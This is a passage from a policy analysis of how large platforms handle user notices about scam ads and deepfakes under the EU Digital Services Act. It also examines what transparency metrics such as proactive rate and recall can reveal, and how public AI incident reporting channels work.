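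The ads that disappeared before review are harder to judge. TikTok's library includes ads that have stopped running, although BEUC describes all 893 as active. Scammers also withdraw ads quickly, and the European broadcasters' association EBU (2026) complains that many celebrity scams vanish within 24 hours and resurface later. If an ad runs for one day and the platform takes two days to review a notice, even a correct decision comes too late. In one of BEUC's cases, Meta replied after two days that the advertiser had already removed the ad.

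### What the companies replied

Some replies suggest that nobody had looked at the notice carefully. According to BEUC, Meta rejected notices from consumer groups in Portugal and Slovenia by saying they linked to the whole ad library instead of a single ad, although both groups had linked to the ad itself. The Slovenian group wrote back and Meta removed the ad, but an ordinary user might well have given up after the first reply.

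Google took 22 days to ask for the web address of an ad from an unregistered lender, and replied with an automatic message when it received the address. In another case, Google did not recognise the law that BEUC had cited, and removed the ad about a month after the notice, once BEUC had sent a link to the law. TikTok told a French group that an advertiser had already withdrawn an ad, but the ad still seemed to be online.

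A scammer can replace a removed ad within minutes, so stopping the advertiser matters more than removing the ad. Article 23 requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post illegal content. The groups reported nine ads from the advertiser TRIPSOFT LIMITED to TikTok, which removed one. The removed ad's page then carried a message that TikTok had suspended the account, but BEUC found the account still active and got no decision on the other eight ads.

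By 30 March 2026, Google had removed three of the 20 advertisers the groups reported. All three companies' transparency reports list zero suspensions of repeat offenders, according to BEUC. Google's three removals suggest that a company can close accounts under its own rules without counting them as suspensions in these reports.

Platforms sometimes acted later than their first reply implied. The groups sent Meta notices about four ads from an advertiser called Fast Loan. Meta removed one and ignored the notice about another, and the advertiser withdrew the other two. When the groups checked a couple of weeks later, Meta had removed three of the four for breaking its rules. BEUC stated that more than 300 of the reported ads remained active on Meta, but it got that figure by adding up the rejected and ignored notices, so the number is uncertain.

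### Trusted flaggers

The consumer groups filed some notices as individual users, some as organisations and some as trusted flaggers. Meta took down almost all the ads that trusted flaggers reported. TikTok usually told trusted flaggers what it had decided, but BEUC did not see it do the same for other reporters. This is probably the test's clearest sign that the companies can handle notices properly when they prioritise them. However, trusted flaggers may also pick clearer cases and explain them better, so matched sets of ads, like the matched images in the Michigan audit, would have made the comparison stronger.

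Platforms can reject notices even from trusted flaggers. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) used its trusted flagger status to report an ad that promised €30,000 a month in passive income from shares, but Meta rejected the notice. TikTok rejected a vzbv notice about an investment offer with "no risk", and rejected it again after an internal complaint.

The federation had similar problems from June to December 2025, its first months as a trusted flagger, when it reported fake shops, false health claims and unsafe products on 13 platforms. Platforms removed about half of the content, according to vzbv's *Trusted flagger* (2026), and some replied late or not at all. BEUC's figures are 28 removed and 25 not removed out of 60.

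The DSA gives trusted flaggers' notices priority but does not fund the flaggers. If 50 organisations each reported as much as the German federation did, they would file about 3,000 notices in seven months, while the Commission counts scam ads on Facebook and Instagram in the millions. A lack of resources was also the main reason BEUC's test covered so few Google ads.

Platforms benefit from this work, but it would be awkward for them to pay for it directly because trusted flaggers must be independent of platforms. Public grants, perhaps funded by a levy on platforms, could avoid that conflict. Even with more funding, notices would still arrive too late to stop scams that last only a day.

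People and organisations with direct knowledge of a fake can also have trouble getting platforms to act on their reports. The EBU says that platforms often refuse to act when media outlets report scams involving their journalists, on the grounds that an outlet cannot act on a journalist's behalf. This is a weak reason when the content is illegal regardless of who complains, as with fraud, because Article 16 allows any person or organisation to report it. The reason makes more sense when the legality of an image depends on whether the journalist agreed to its use.

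### What the appeals show

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reviews platforms' decisions under Article 21. According to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), it received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026. It overturned the platform's decision in 74% of the cases where it could review the content.

From April to September 2026, fraud and scams produced more eligible disputes than any other subject. Examples included romance scams that used deepfakes, and cryptocurrency videos that encouraged people to copy malicious code from ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the Centre found breaches of the platform's rules in 86% of more than 1,000 cases where the platform had left a suspected scam online after someone reported it.

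It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms get 74% of all their decisions wrong, or that they wrongly reject 86% of scam reports. People choose which decisions to dispute, and they are more likely to dispute wrong ones. If they are *k* times as likely to dispute a wrong decision as a right one, then

odds of error among disputed decisions = *k* × odds of error among all decisions.

An overturn rate of 74% means odds of about 2.85 to 1. The table shows what share of all decisions would be wrong for different values of *k*, assuming the Centre judges every dispute correctly.

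| How many times likelier people are to dispute a wrong decision than a right one | Share of all decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |

Nobody knows *k*, so the Centre's results are compatible with either a very high or a low error rate. They do show that platforms left up many scams after users reported them, and that an outside reviewer could usually see the mistake from the content and the rules alone.

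Cases are filtered a second time when the Centre tries to obtain the content. It can look at a scam that is still public, but it needs the platform's help to see a deleted post or the material behind an account suspension. The cases it can review therefore lean towards content that platforms left up. In its previous report, covering April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre disagreed with 63% of decisions to leave content up and 52% of decisions to remove it, according to *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* (Glismann, 2026).

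The overall overturn rate in that report was 59%. The rise to 74% may mean that platforms' decisions got worse, but much of it could be due to the growing number of scam disputes, which had an 86% overturn rate. The two reports share six months of data, so the rate in the newest six months was probably above 74%.

Platforms often withhold the content the Centre needs. In the latest period, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items that were no longer public and received two. In the previous period, it made more than 10,000 decisions but could examine the content in just under 3,000. In the rest, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had supplied nothing.

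Such default decisions are not evidence that the platform was wrong. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre sided with the user in only about a third of the suspension cases it could review. Meta may also have been right about many of the other suspensions, or it may have supplied the content mostly where it had a strong case.

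A platform also loses little by staying silent, because it can ignore the Centre's decision. The Centre decided more than 1,000 hate speech disputes brought by civil society organisations, but Glismann reports that it knew of only a handful in which the platform carried out the decision. Winning an appeal may therefore change nothing for someone reporting a scam or a deepfake, and the content may have done most of its harm before the ruling.

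### Forms that discourage notices

Users have to find the legal route before any of this can help them. Sekwenz and colleagues examined how hard that is by interviewing 12 regulators and professional reporters. The participants went through diagrams of every step in Facebook's and TikTok's reporting forms as of May 2024. Facebook had four versions of its form for illegal content, one each for France, Germany and Austria and another for the rest of the EU.

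The experts thought the DSA gave users more power but also more work. A user has to decide whether content is illegal or only breaks the platform's rules, and then take part in what is in effect a legal process. They may have to do this while upset by what they have just seen. Even the experts found it hard to tell how platforms reached their decisions. The study didn't observe ordinary users, so it identifies likely obstacles but doesn't measure how many people they stop.

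A deepfake investment ad is probably illegal and also breaks the platform's rules, so a user who reports it must choose between the two grounds. If the user picks the familiar category for scams, the platform may treat the complaint as an ordinary user report instead of a notice of illegal content.

EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, argues that platforms design their forms to produce this outcome. It calls the obstacles "sludge", unnecessary steps that wear people down until they give up. The menu first offers categories such as hate speech and harassment, all of which lead to a report under the platform's own rules. Users must scroll to find the option for illegal content, which opens a separate web form. There they must give details of the legal violation, and may be asked whether they would rather report a breach of the platform's rules.

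The forms have these effects, but that does not prove the companies intended them. A platform needs to know which law an item may break, and it can often remove a scam faster under its own rules than after a legal assessment. Asking users for the legal analysis is harder to defend, because most users lack the company's access to lawyers.

The problem extends beyond Meta. vzbv's *Consumer association finds violations in reporting illegal content* (2026) describes a review of ten social media platforms and online marketplaces between October 2025 and January 2026. The reviewers found long click paths, confusing lists and forms that asked for the same information twice. Some platforms didn't confirm that they had received a notice. On the five social media platforms, children had to use the same reporting process as adults.

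On 24 October 2025, the European Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta's reporting and appeal tools on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It found that Meta made users take unnecessary steps and seemed to use "dark patterns", deceptive designs that could confuse and discourage them. Meta denied breaking the law, according to an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

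The Commission never issued a final decision on those findings. Meta offered to change its tools, and the Commission made the offer legally binding on 30 November 2026, as it announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes.

Under the commitments described in The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. They can choose a common category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will fill in their name and the web address if they are logged in. Meta will separate notices about illegal content from complaints under its own rules, and remove messages that suggest seeing a lawyer first. People who appeal a moderation decision will get a text box and can attach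 up to three files.

Requiring fewer clicks could make a large difference. If 10% of the remaining users gave up at each click, 81% of those who start would reach the form after two clicks, 31% after 11, and 12% after 20. Real users probably don't drop out at such a steady rate, but an effect of this size is plausible, since the design of the page changed reporting elevenfold in Ofcom's experiment.

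On these assumptions, Meta would receive between 2.6 and 6.7 times as many notices. Unless it also expanded its review capacity, the share it handled well could fall.

*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) raises a similar doubt about appeals, because letting users add text and attachments helps only if someone considers them. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 cases of suspected online censorship across Europe in 2026, wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work software will do. She also wants deadlines for reversing wrongful suspensions. The Commission told Stroebele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta's reporting tools fully compliant, and that it could open new proceedings.

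### The findings on scam advertisements

Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta in a different part of the same investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and Meta had failed to assess this risk properly or take effective measures against it. The Commission singled out ads that use AI-generated or manipulated content to make public figures appear to have made money from an investment.

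As part of the case, the Commission found that Meta did not give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads they had identified. It wants Meta to let people easily report large numbers of ads at once. The changes Meta promised in November may not allow this. Being able to report an ad in two clicks is a great improvement for somebody with one suspicious ad, but a consumer group with 500 still needs a way to submit them together.

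The Commission also asks for measures that don't depend on users, including verifying advertisers, training reviewers better and exchanging warning signs with banks. These could catch ads that no user recognises as scams. Complaints still helped to build the case. Regulators in Ireland, the Czech Republic and Austria had passed some on to the Commission, and BEUC had given it the results of its test. A notice that doesn't get an ad removed can still help a regulator, although probably too late for the people the ad deceived.

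BEUC and the Commission disagree about what Meta had acknowledged. BEUC wrote that Meta's risk report of September 2024 did not contain the words "scam" or "fraud". The Commission found that Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports and that the risk had remained largely unchanged. The Commission is probably more reliable on this point, because it had Meta's answers to its requests for information. Its account is also more damaging to Meta, because it would mean that Meta knew about the problem for years.

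Meta had not commented when Smalley reported the findings on 3 December. It can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. The maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, would be about $9.9 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue. Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser could cost roughly the same amount, including lost revenue.

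## What transparency reports can show about missed abuse

The European Commission can demand internal information from Meta, but outsiders mostly have to rely on platforms' transparency reports. The best-known measure of detection in these reports is the proactive rate, the share of removed violating items that the platform found before any user reported them. Companies cite high rates as evidence that they catch most abuse, but a platform can also raise its rate by ignoring user reports.

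### How ignoring reports improves the proactive rate

Suppose a platform removes 900 items unprompted and receives valid reports about 200 others. If it acts on all the reports, its proactive rate is 900/1,100, or 82%. If it acts on only 4% of them, it removes 908 items in total and its proactive rate rises to 900/908, or 99%, even though it left up 192 items that users had correctly reported.

Let *P* be the number of items the platform removes unprompted, *V* the number of other items that draw a valid report, and *a* the share of those that it removes. Then

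proactive rate = *P* / (*P* + *aV*).

A platform's rate rises when it finds more abuse, but also when it acts on fewer reports or makes the report button harder to find. If a better form doubled the valid reports to 400 and the platform acted on all of them, it would remove 200 more items and its rate would fall from 82% to 69%.

Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) acknowledges that the rate can fall when user reporting improves. It also acknowledges that the rate leaves out violations Meta never detected, and doesn't show how long detected violations stayed up or how many people saw them. A spam attack can raise the rate even if detection hasn't improved. If spammers post the same link 10 million times and Meta's software recognises it, the rate goes up until the attack ends.

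Meta also classifies some removals as proactive even though they began with a user report. If someone reports a Page and a reviewer finds violating posts on it, Meta counts those posts as its own discoveries unless users had reported them individually.

### The 92% and 99% claims

Meta says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. That makes about 146 million removed before a report and 13 million after one. These figures don't include how many reported scam ads stayed up. The table shows what that number would be at different removal rates for validly reported scam ads.

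| Share of reported scam ads that Meta removed | Reported scam ads left up | Proactive rate if Meta had removed those too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 92% |
| 50% | 13 million | 85% |
| 25% | 38 million | 74% |
| 10% | 114 million | 53% |

Meta's statement is true in every row. Outsiders can't tell which row is closest to reality, because the staff estimate that Meta mishandled 96% of valid reports covered messages in 2023, and BEUC chose the ads in its test, so they may not be representative.

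People may also have seen the ads that Meta removed "before anyone reported them." An ad with a fake celebrity endorsement may run for weeks without a complaint because it fools everybody. If Meta's software eventually finds the ad, Meta counts it as a proactive removal, so a more convincing deepfake is more likely to improve the company's figure.

Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) also lists among the company's results a fall of more than 50% in user reports about scam ads over 15 months. Fewer reports raise the proactive rate even if the platform finds no more scams itself. In the example above, if valid reports fell from 200 to 100 and the platform acted on all of them, the rate would rise from 82% to 90%. This would happen whether scams had become rarer or just harder for users to recognise.

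The rate for fake accounts is higher still. According to Meta's *Our Policies Against Scams and Fraud* (2026), the company removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, 99.90% of them before anyone reported them. It had acted against 692 million in the previous quarter. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts rose from about 4% to about 5% of Facebook's daily users over the same two quarters, and 5% is about 50 million fake accounts for every billion daily users.

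Much of the 1.1 billion probably consists of accounts that few people encountered. Meta says its software often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, and it already excludes blocked sign-up attempts from the count. If spammers made another billion crude accounts and Meta deleted them, the rate would rise to about 99.95%, but this wouldn't help someone chatting with a convincing fake. The NATO centre's experiment was more useful because it started with accounts known to be fake, and Facebook removed 39% of them within five weeks.

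According to Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*, the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads that year and stopped over 99% of them before anyone saw them. This is a stricter test than stopping an ad before someone reports it. But the total includes only ads that Google caught, and up to 83 million of those may have been seen first. Ignoring user reports raises this percentage too, because any ad removed after a user reports it has already been seen.

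Google and Meta both used these figures to answer BEUC's complaint, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*. A Google spokesperson said the company blocks "over 99% of violating ads before they ever run". Taken literally, this means Google misses fewer than one violating ad in 100, which its data can't establish. Neither company's figure rebuts BEUC's finding that the platforms rejected or ignored more than half of its notices. Google also says its Gemini AI models helped it act on four times as many user reports as in 2024. It gives no totals, so the share it acted on could have risen from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, or not at all if reports also quadrupled.

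### Measuring what people see

Meta has argued that prevalence, the share of all views that are of violating content, is a better measure than the proactive rate. Rosen (2021), Meta's vice president of integrity, made this argument in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, a public post defending the company's work on hate speech after leaked documents had drawn criticism of it. He wrote that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, but that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The prevalence of hate speech was about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000.

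Meta estimates prevalence by sampling the content people saw and having it labelled to find how much broke the rules. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) compares this to measuring pollutants in the air. A platform can't lower its prevalence figure by ignoring reports, because the content it leaves up keeps collecting views and can still turn up in the sample.

The prevalence estimate depends on reviewers labelling content accurately. In late 2025, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram seemed to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. A reviewer who mistakes a deepfake for a genuine recording will label it harmless, so prevalence excludes the same fakes that users miss. Prevalence also counts every view equally, although one view of an investment scam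 can cost somebody their savings. In late 2025, according to Platformer, no platform published the prevalence of scams. Meta has since promised more comprehensive data on fraud.

Readers still need prevalence figures to interpret changes in the proactive rate. In January 2025, Meta decided to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations, which would lower the rate even if its software worked as well as before. Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters of that year and concluded that users were seeing more bullying, but the fall alone doesn't show that. Meta says prevalence stayed largely unchanged for most problem areas.

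Meta now reports that it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals. The figure differs from precision, which Meta defines elsewhere as the share of removed items that broke the rules, and neither measures abuse that stayed up.

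### Reports received and reports acted on

To measure how a platform responds to user reports, readers need to know how many items users reported and what happened to each. Snap comes close to publishing this, since it lists the enforcement actions it took in response to reports. The figures that larger platforms publish are less useful.

X's *Global Transparency Report H2 2024* lists 181.7 million user reports from July to December 2024, excluding spam. In the same period, X removed or labelled 10.1 million posts and suspended 4.2 million accounts. These actions include violations X found itself, so dividing them by the number of reports does not show what share of reports X acted on. For non-consensual nudity, there were more than 195,000 removals and suspensions but only 76,392 reports. X also says that malicious reporting inflated the number of reports in this category and in child sexual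 exploitation, and that its figures do not account for abuse it missed.

X does publish the outcomes of copyright complaints, which could get it sued. It received 230,392 copyright notices in those six months and acted on 147,025, or 64%. It does not publish the outcomes of reports about nudity, the category it ignored in the Michigan audit.

Even within one category, reports and actions may not match. X (2025) explains in a report for India that if users report a post under one rule and X removes it under another, X records the action under the second rule. If Snap does the same, its 0.4% rate of action on impersonation reports could understate how often it acted on them, because it may have removed some of the reported accounts as scams.

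TikTok removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 99.3% of them proactively, according to IT-Online. That leaves about 1.3 million removed after a report. In the last quarter of 2021, when TikTok removed 86 million videos, user reports led to nearly 5% of the removals, or about four million. If the two figures use the same definition, removals after a report have fallen by roughly two thirds while total removals have doubled. TikTok's software may now find what users used to report, or TikTok may act on fewer reports, and either change would raise the proactive rate.

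TikTok's European figures can't be compared directly over time either. Global Dating Insights puts the platform's EU removals at about 112 million in the second half of 2025, but that total included comments for the first time.

YouTube divides its removals by whether software or a person flagged the item. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, YouTube originally reported removing 843 million comments from July to September 2023, 0.5% of them after human flagging. It later revised its comment data for that period because of bugs in its reporting system. The original figures imply that YouTube removed about 4.2 million comments after human flagging. That total excludes flags YouTube rejected, and it counts a different kind of item from TikTok's videos or X's accounts. For reports that led to removals, Meta refers readers to its transparency reports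 under EU law.

### The EU's database and the companies' own reports

Those EU reports now follow a common template, which should make platforms easier to compare. The DSA also requires platforms to record each decision to restrict content, and the grounds for it, in a public database. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the two sources against each other for the second half of 2025, the first period under the new template. They analysed 630 million database records from eight platforms.

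The table gives the number of actions each platform took after notices of illegal content from users and organisations, excluding trusted flaggers. The two columns should roughly agree.

| Platform | Actions in the company's own report | Actions in the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| X | 388,095 | none |
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 |
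| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 |

The number of notices Snapchat acted on is almost 600 times as high in the database as in its own report. According to the database, Snapchat acted on more notices than the other seven platforms combined, but according to the platforms' reports, it acted on fewer than 1% as many as YouTube. YouTube reported 84 actions on notices from trusted flaggers, but the database contains only one.

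Trujillo and colleagues stress that the causes can't be determined from the data, nor can which source is closer to the truth. Snapchat may have counted ordinary user reports as legal notices in one source but not the other. X's "none" is partly a matter of labelling, because X sent the database about 220,000 records, all attributed to notices of an unspecified type. Even if all of those records belonged in the table, some 170,000 actions would still be missing.

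The EU template separates actions that follow a legal notice from actions on a platform's own initiative, so an item that a user reported under the platform's own rules may count as the platform's initiative. The eight platforms reported about 794 million actions on their own initiative and 1.2 million after notices, but some of the 99.8% classed as their own initiative may have followed user reports.

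The database records only decisions to restrict something. Platforms send no record when they reject or ignore a report, so even better data entry would not let the database measure underresponse.

In the new reports, platforms must state the recall of their automated moderation, meaning the share of all real violations that it catches. This figure should reveal missed abuse. X reported 99%, TikTok 94%, Instagram 73% and Facebook 52%. YouTube reported 99.96% for ads and 0.15% for users' content.

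These figures can't all measure the same thing. EU law requires platforms to explain their methods but lets them choose those methods, and recall depends on how a platform estimates the violations it didn't find. Facebook's figure may be lower than X's because Facebook used a harder test, so the figures don't establish that X misses far less abuse.

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.00, which is compatible with a recall of 52% when few items break the rules. If 1,000 items in a million break the rules and software catches 520 of them, it misses 480. At Facebook's stated precision of 96%, it also wrongly removes about 22. It has still made the right decision on 99.95% of all items, which rounds to 1.00.

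### What the data show about AI-generated content

Hardly any of these figures separate AI-generated content from the rest. X's report has ten categories of abuse but none for AI, and its nudity figures combine real and AI-made images. Google's list of advertising violations has no AI category either. TikTok does publish a count of videos removed under its rules on edited and AI-generated media, which was 14,261 worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to Interspace Music's *TikTok Removes Over 884,000 Videos in Kenya in Q1 2026*. That is about one removal in 13,000. The count is a poor guide to how common AI-enabled abuse is, because TikTok could remove a deepfake investment video under its fraud rules instead.

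The EU database lets platforms tag an item as synthetic media. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found that, of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, only Instagram and X seem to use the tag. Trujillo and colleagues report that X applied it to nearly all of its roughly 220,000 records and marked only a few dozen as text. Those labels are hard to believe, because X users mostly post text.

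Instagram's records are more informative. Between January 2025 and September 2026, 9.31% of them concerned synthetic media, and Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of those items. But researchers can't filter the database for decisions to add an AI label, so they largely can't see this milder outcome. The figure therefore doesn't show that Instagram removes or demotes nearly all the AI content it finds. The synthetic media tag also describes the item, not the offence, so it doesn't show that Instagram removed anything for being AI-made.

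A platform can't tag AI-generated content that it doesn't recognise. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested recognition by making 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploading them to the four platforms, for a total of 59 uploads. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried signals of their origin that free tools could detect. The team also had experts check 500 public posts found through searches on subjects such as war, floods and AI. The platforms themselves had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes identified on sensitive subjects. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

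### A ceiling on recall

A company's records can sometimes prove that it missed abuse. If the company leaves an item up, then removes it after a report because the item had broken the rules all along, it has confirmed a miss. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, use these cases to calculate the highest recall a platform could have had. All three work at Meta, but their paper is theoretical and contains no results from Meta or any other platform.

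Let *T* be the number of violating items the platform correctly removed, *F* the number it missed and *C* the number of confirmed misses. An item that users had to bring to the platform's attention counts as missed, even though the platform removed it in the end. Recall is *T*/(*T* + *F*). Nobody knows *F*, but it can't be smaller than *C*, so

recall ≤ *T* / (*T* + *C*).

In the paper's illustration, a platform makes one million removals and confirms 140,000 misses. If every removal was correct, its recall, the share of violations it caught, is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. Wrongful removals can only lower this ceiling. If the platform reversed 47,000 removals on appeal, at most 953,000 were correct, and the ceiling falls to 87.2%. A company that had promised to catch 95% of violations would have broken its promise on either calculation. Confirmed misses above about 5.3% of removals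 are enough to show that a platform fell short of a 95% target.

User reports are a biased sample of abuse, since people report what they recognise and what angers them. This bias would make an estimate of *F* unreliable, but the ceiling on recall still holds. Suppose the platform missed 500,000 items, so that its true recall is 67%. If users report 140,000 of them and the platform confirms those reports, the ceiling is 87.7%. If they report only 10,000 obvious ones, the ceiling is 99%, which is correct but less informative. Biased reporting can't push the ceiling below 67%, because the confirmed misses are a subset of all the misses.

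The calculation does need several conditions:

- The figures must cover the same kind of abuse, country, language and period, and each missed item must count only once, however many people reported it.
- *T* must include correct removals by every team and system. If another team had correctly removed 500,000 more items, the true ceiling would be 91.5%, and 87.7% would be too low.
- The platform must have removed the reported item under the same rules and on the same evidence as when it left it up. If some removals don't qualify, *C* has to shrink accordingly. Even if half of the 140,000 were not real misses, the ceiling would be 93.5%, still short of a 95% target.

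The condition about evidence excludes many deepfakes. When a woman tells a platform that she never said the words in a video, she gives its reviewers information they could not have had before. Removing the video is a new decision and doesn't prove that the earlier one was wrong. The ceiling is also based on the platform's own rules, so scams that those rules don't cover, like most of the examples Singapore's police sent to Meta, never count as misses.

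The formula closely resembles the proactive rate. If a platform's unprompted removals are all correct, and every removal after a report confirms a miss, the two are equal. In that case, Meta's 92% means that its own detection caught at most 92% of scam ads. The real share could be 80% or 30%. Real data would meet these assumptions only roughly, partly because users may report some ads before the software has had time to check them.

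The ceiling has the same weakness as the proactive rate, because the platform decides which misses to confirm. Suppose users validly report 140,000 missed items. If the platform confirms them all, the ceiling is 87.7%. If it acts on only 4% of them, it confirms 5,600 misses and the ceiling rises to 99.4%. The higher ceiling is still valid, but it leaves out most of the misses that users found. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a fall in confirmed reports is never an improvement by itself. They also note that EU law makes platforms disclose their recall without committing to a target in advance, so there is no target that the ceiling could show they missed.

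An outside auditor could recover much of the hidden evidence by checking a random sample of rejected reports. Suppose the platform that confirmed 5,600 misses also rejected reports about 200,000 other items. If an auditor checked 1,000 of them under the platform's own rules and found 600 violations, the platform had missed about 120,000 more. The estimated ceiling would drop from 99.4% to about 89%.

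## AI incident reporting that relies on the public

Besides platforms, people can report harm from AI to a database, a regulator or the company that built the AI. An AI incident report is a record of such harm, or of a near miss. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that a reporting system open to both developers and users would narrow the gap between what companies know and what governments know. It also warned that the system's operators must weigh the reliability of reports against the cost of processing them, as platforms must.

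The table compares the main channels as of early December 2026.

| Channel | Who may report | What they must supply | Who sorts the reports | What must happen next | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | anyone | a public source | human editors | nothing | the record and its sources |
| OECD monitor | nobody has to, since it works from news coverage | nothing | largely software | nothing | a short entry |
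| California's portal | frontier AI developers and the public | a date, a short description and the reasons it qualifies | a state agency | the agency must review developers' reports and may review the public's | a yearly summary from 2027 |
| EU incident reports | the company that provides the AI system | details of the system, the harm and the likely cause | a national authority or the EU's AI Office | the company investigates and the authority responds | no duty to publish |
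| EU complaints | anyone | grounds for suspecting a breach of the AI Act | a national authority or the AI Office | the authority takes the complaint into account | the AI Office's final decisions |
| Developers' own forms | users and researchers | varies | the developer | usually nothing by law | usually nothing |

Neither California nor the EU appears to have published how many reports or complaints the public has filed through these channels, and the developers do not appear to have published counts for their forms.

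### Databases that work from public sources

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, takes submissions from anyone. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the five-question test that its editors apply. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. For the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A voice-cloning scam counts as a near miss if a bank employee stops the victim from paying.

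The editors don't decide whether an allegation is true, so their titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly". They prefer to start a record from a court filing or a regulator's notice, then independent journalism, then specialised or local coverage. A victim's own social media post ranks last, and they use it when it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

These rules are a sensible defence against false reports, because the editors can't question either side. They also exclude people whose only evidence is private. The Scottish councillor could report the fake video to Meta herself, but the database's editors would have needed a public document about it. The most authoritative one, the Oversight Board's ruling, came ten months after the video.

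The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database doesn't measure how much harm AI does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, and the database added over sixty more in June and July 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious use were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Meta estimated that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day. Most of those may have involved no AI, but even a tiny share of them would far exceed 329.

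*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Raaj and McGregor, 2026) explains that incident databases that rely on public reports can't measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report problems. Self-driving cars are an exception, because their operators must report incidents, and dividing the number of incidents by the distance travelled gives a rate.

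The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches reputable news media for AI incidents. It can find a case without the victim knowing that the monitor exists, but only if a journalist has written about it. AI generates the summaries and classifications in the monitor's entries.

### Meta's scam reports and the OECD's entry

Meta's documents show how much this kind of monitoring can miss. In 2023 Meta's staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of the about 100,000 valid reports users made each week of fraudsters messaging them. The OECD monitor has a November 2025 entry on scams at Meta, based on press coverage of internal documents, but the entry is not about these dismissed reports.

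The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* covers paid advertisements, including the software that rates them for fraud, the 95% certainty threshold and the revenue at stake. The 96% figure concerns what Meta did with complaints about private messages. Both involve scams on Meta's services and information made public through leaked documents, but the entry doesn't mention dismissed user reports, whether about messages or advertisements. Its machine-written summary also applies the 95% threshold to individual ads, whereas Meta used it to decide which advertisers to ban.

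No public database could have recorded the dismissed reports in 2023, because only Meta knew about them. The AI Incident Database's editors might have turned the reports down even if they had seen the documents. The 96% figure is an aggregate rather than a specific event, the fraudsters may not have used AI, and it isn't known whether software or people rejected the reports. The Canadian recruiter's case was a specific event, but hackers had taken over a real account, and the fraud could have worked just as well without AI. The OECD entry qualifies more easily because Meta's advertising software is itself an AI system.

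If Meta had continued to mishandle 96,000 valid reports a week, it would have mishandled about 9.6 million more in the roughly 100 weeks between the end of 2023 and the OECD entry. The entry does not mention any of these reports.

### California's portal

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also give the public a way to report these incidents.

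The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, so the person filing it doesn't have to supply logs or a news article. Cal OES promises confidentiality on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the portal.

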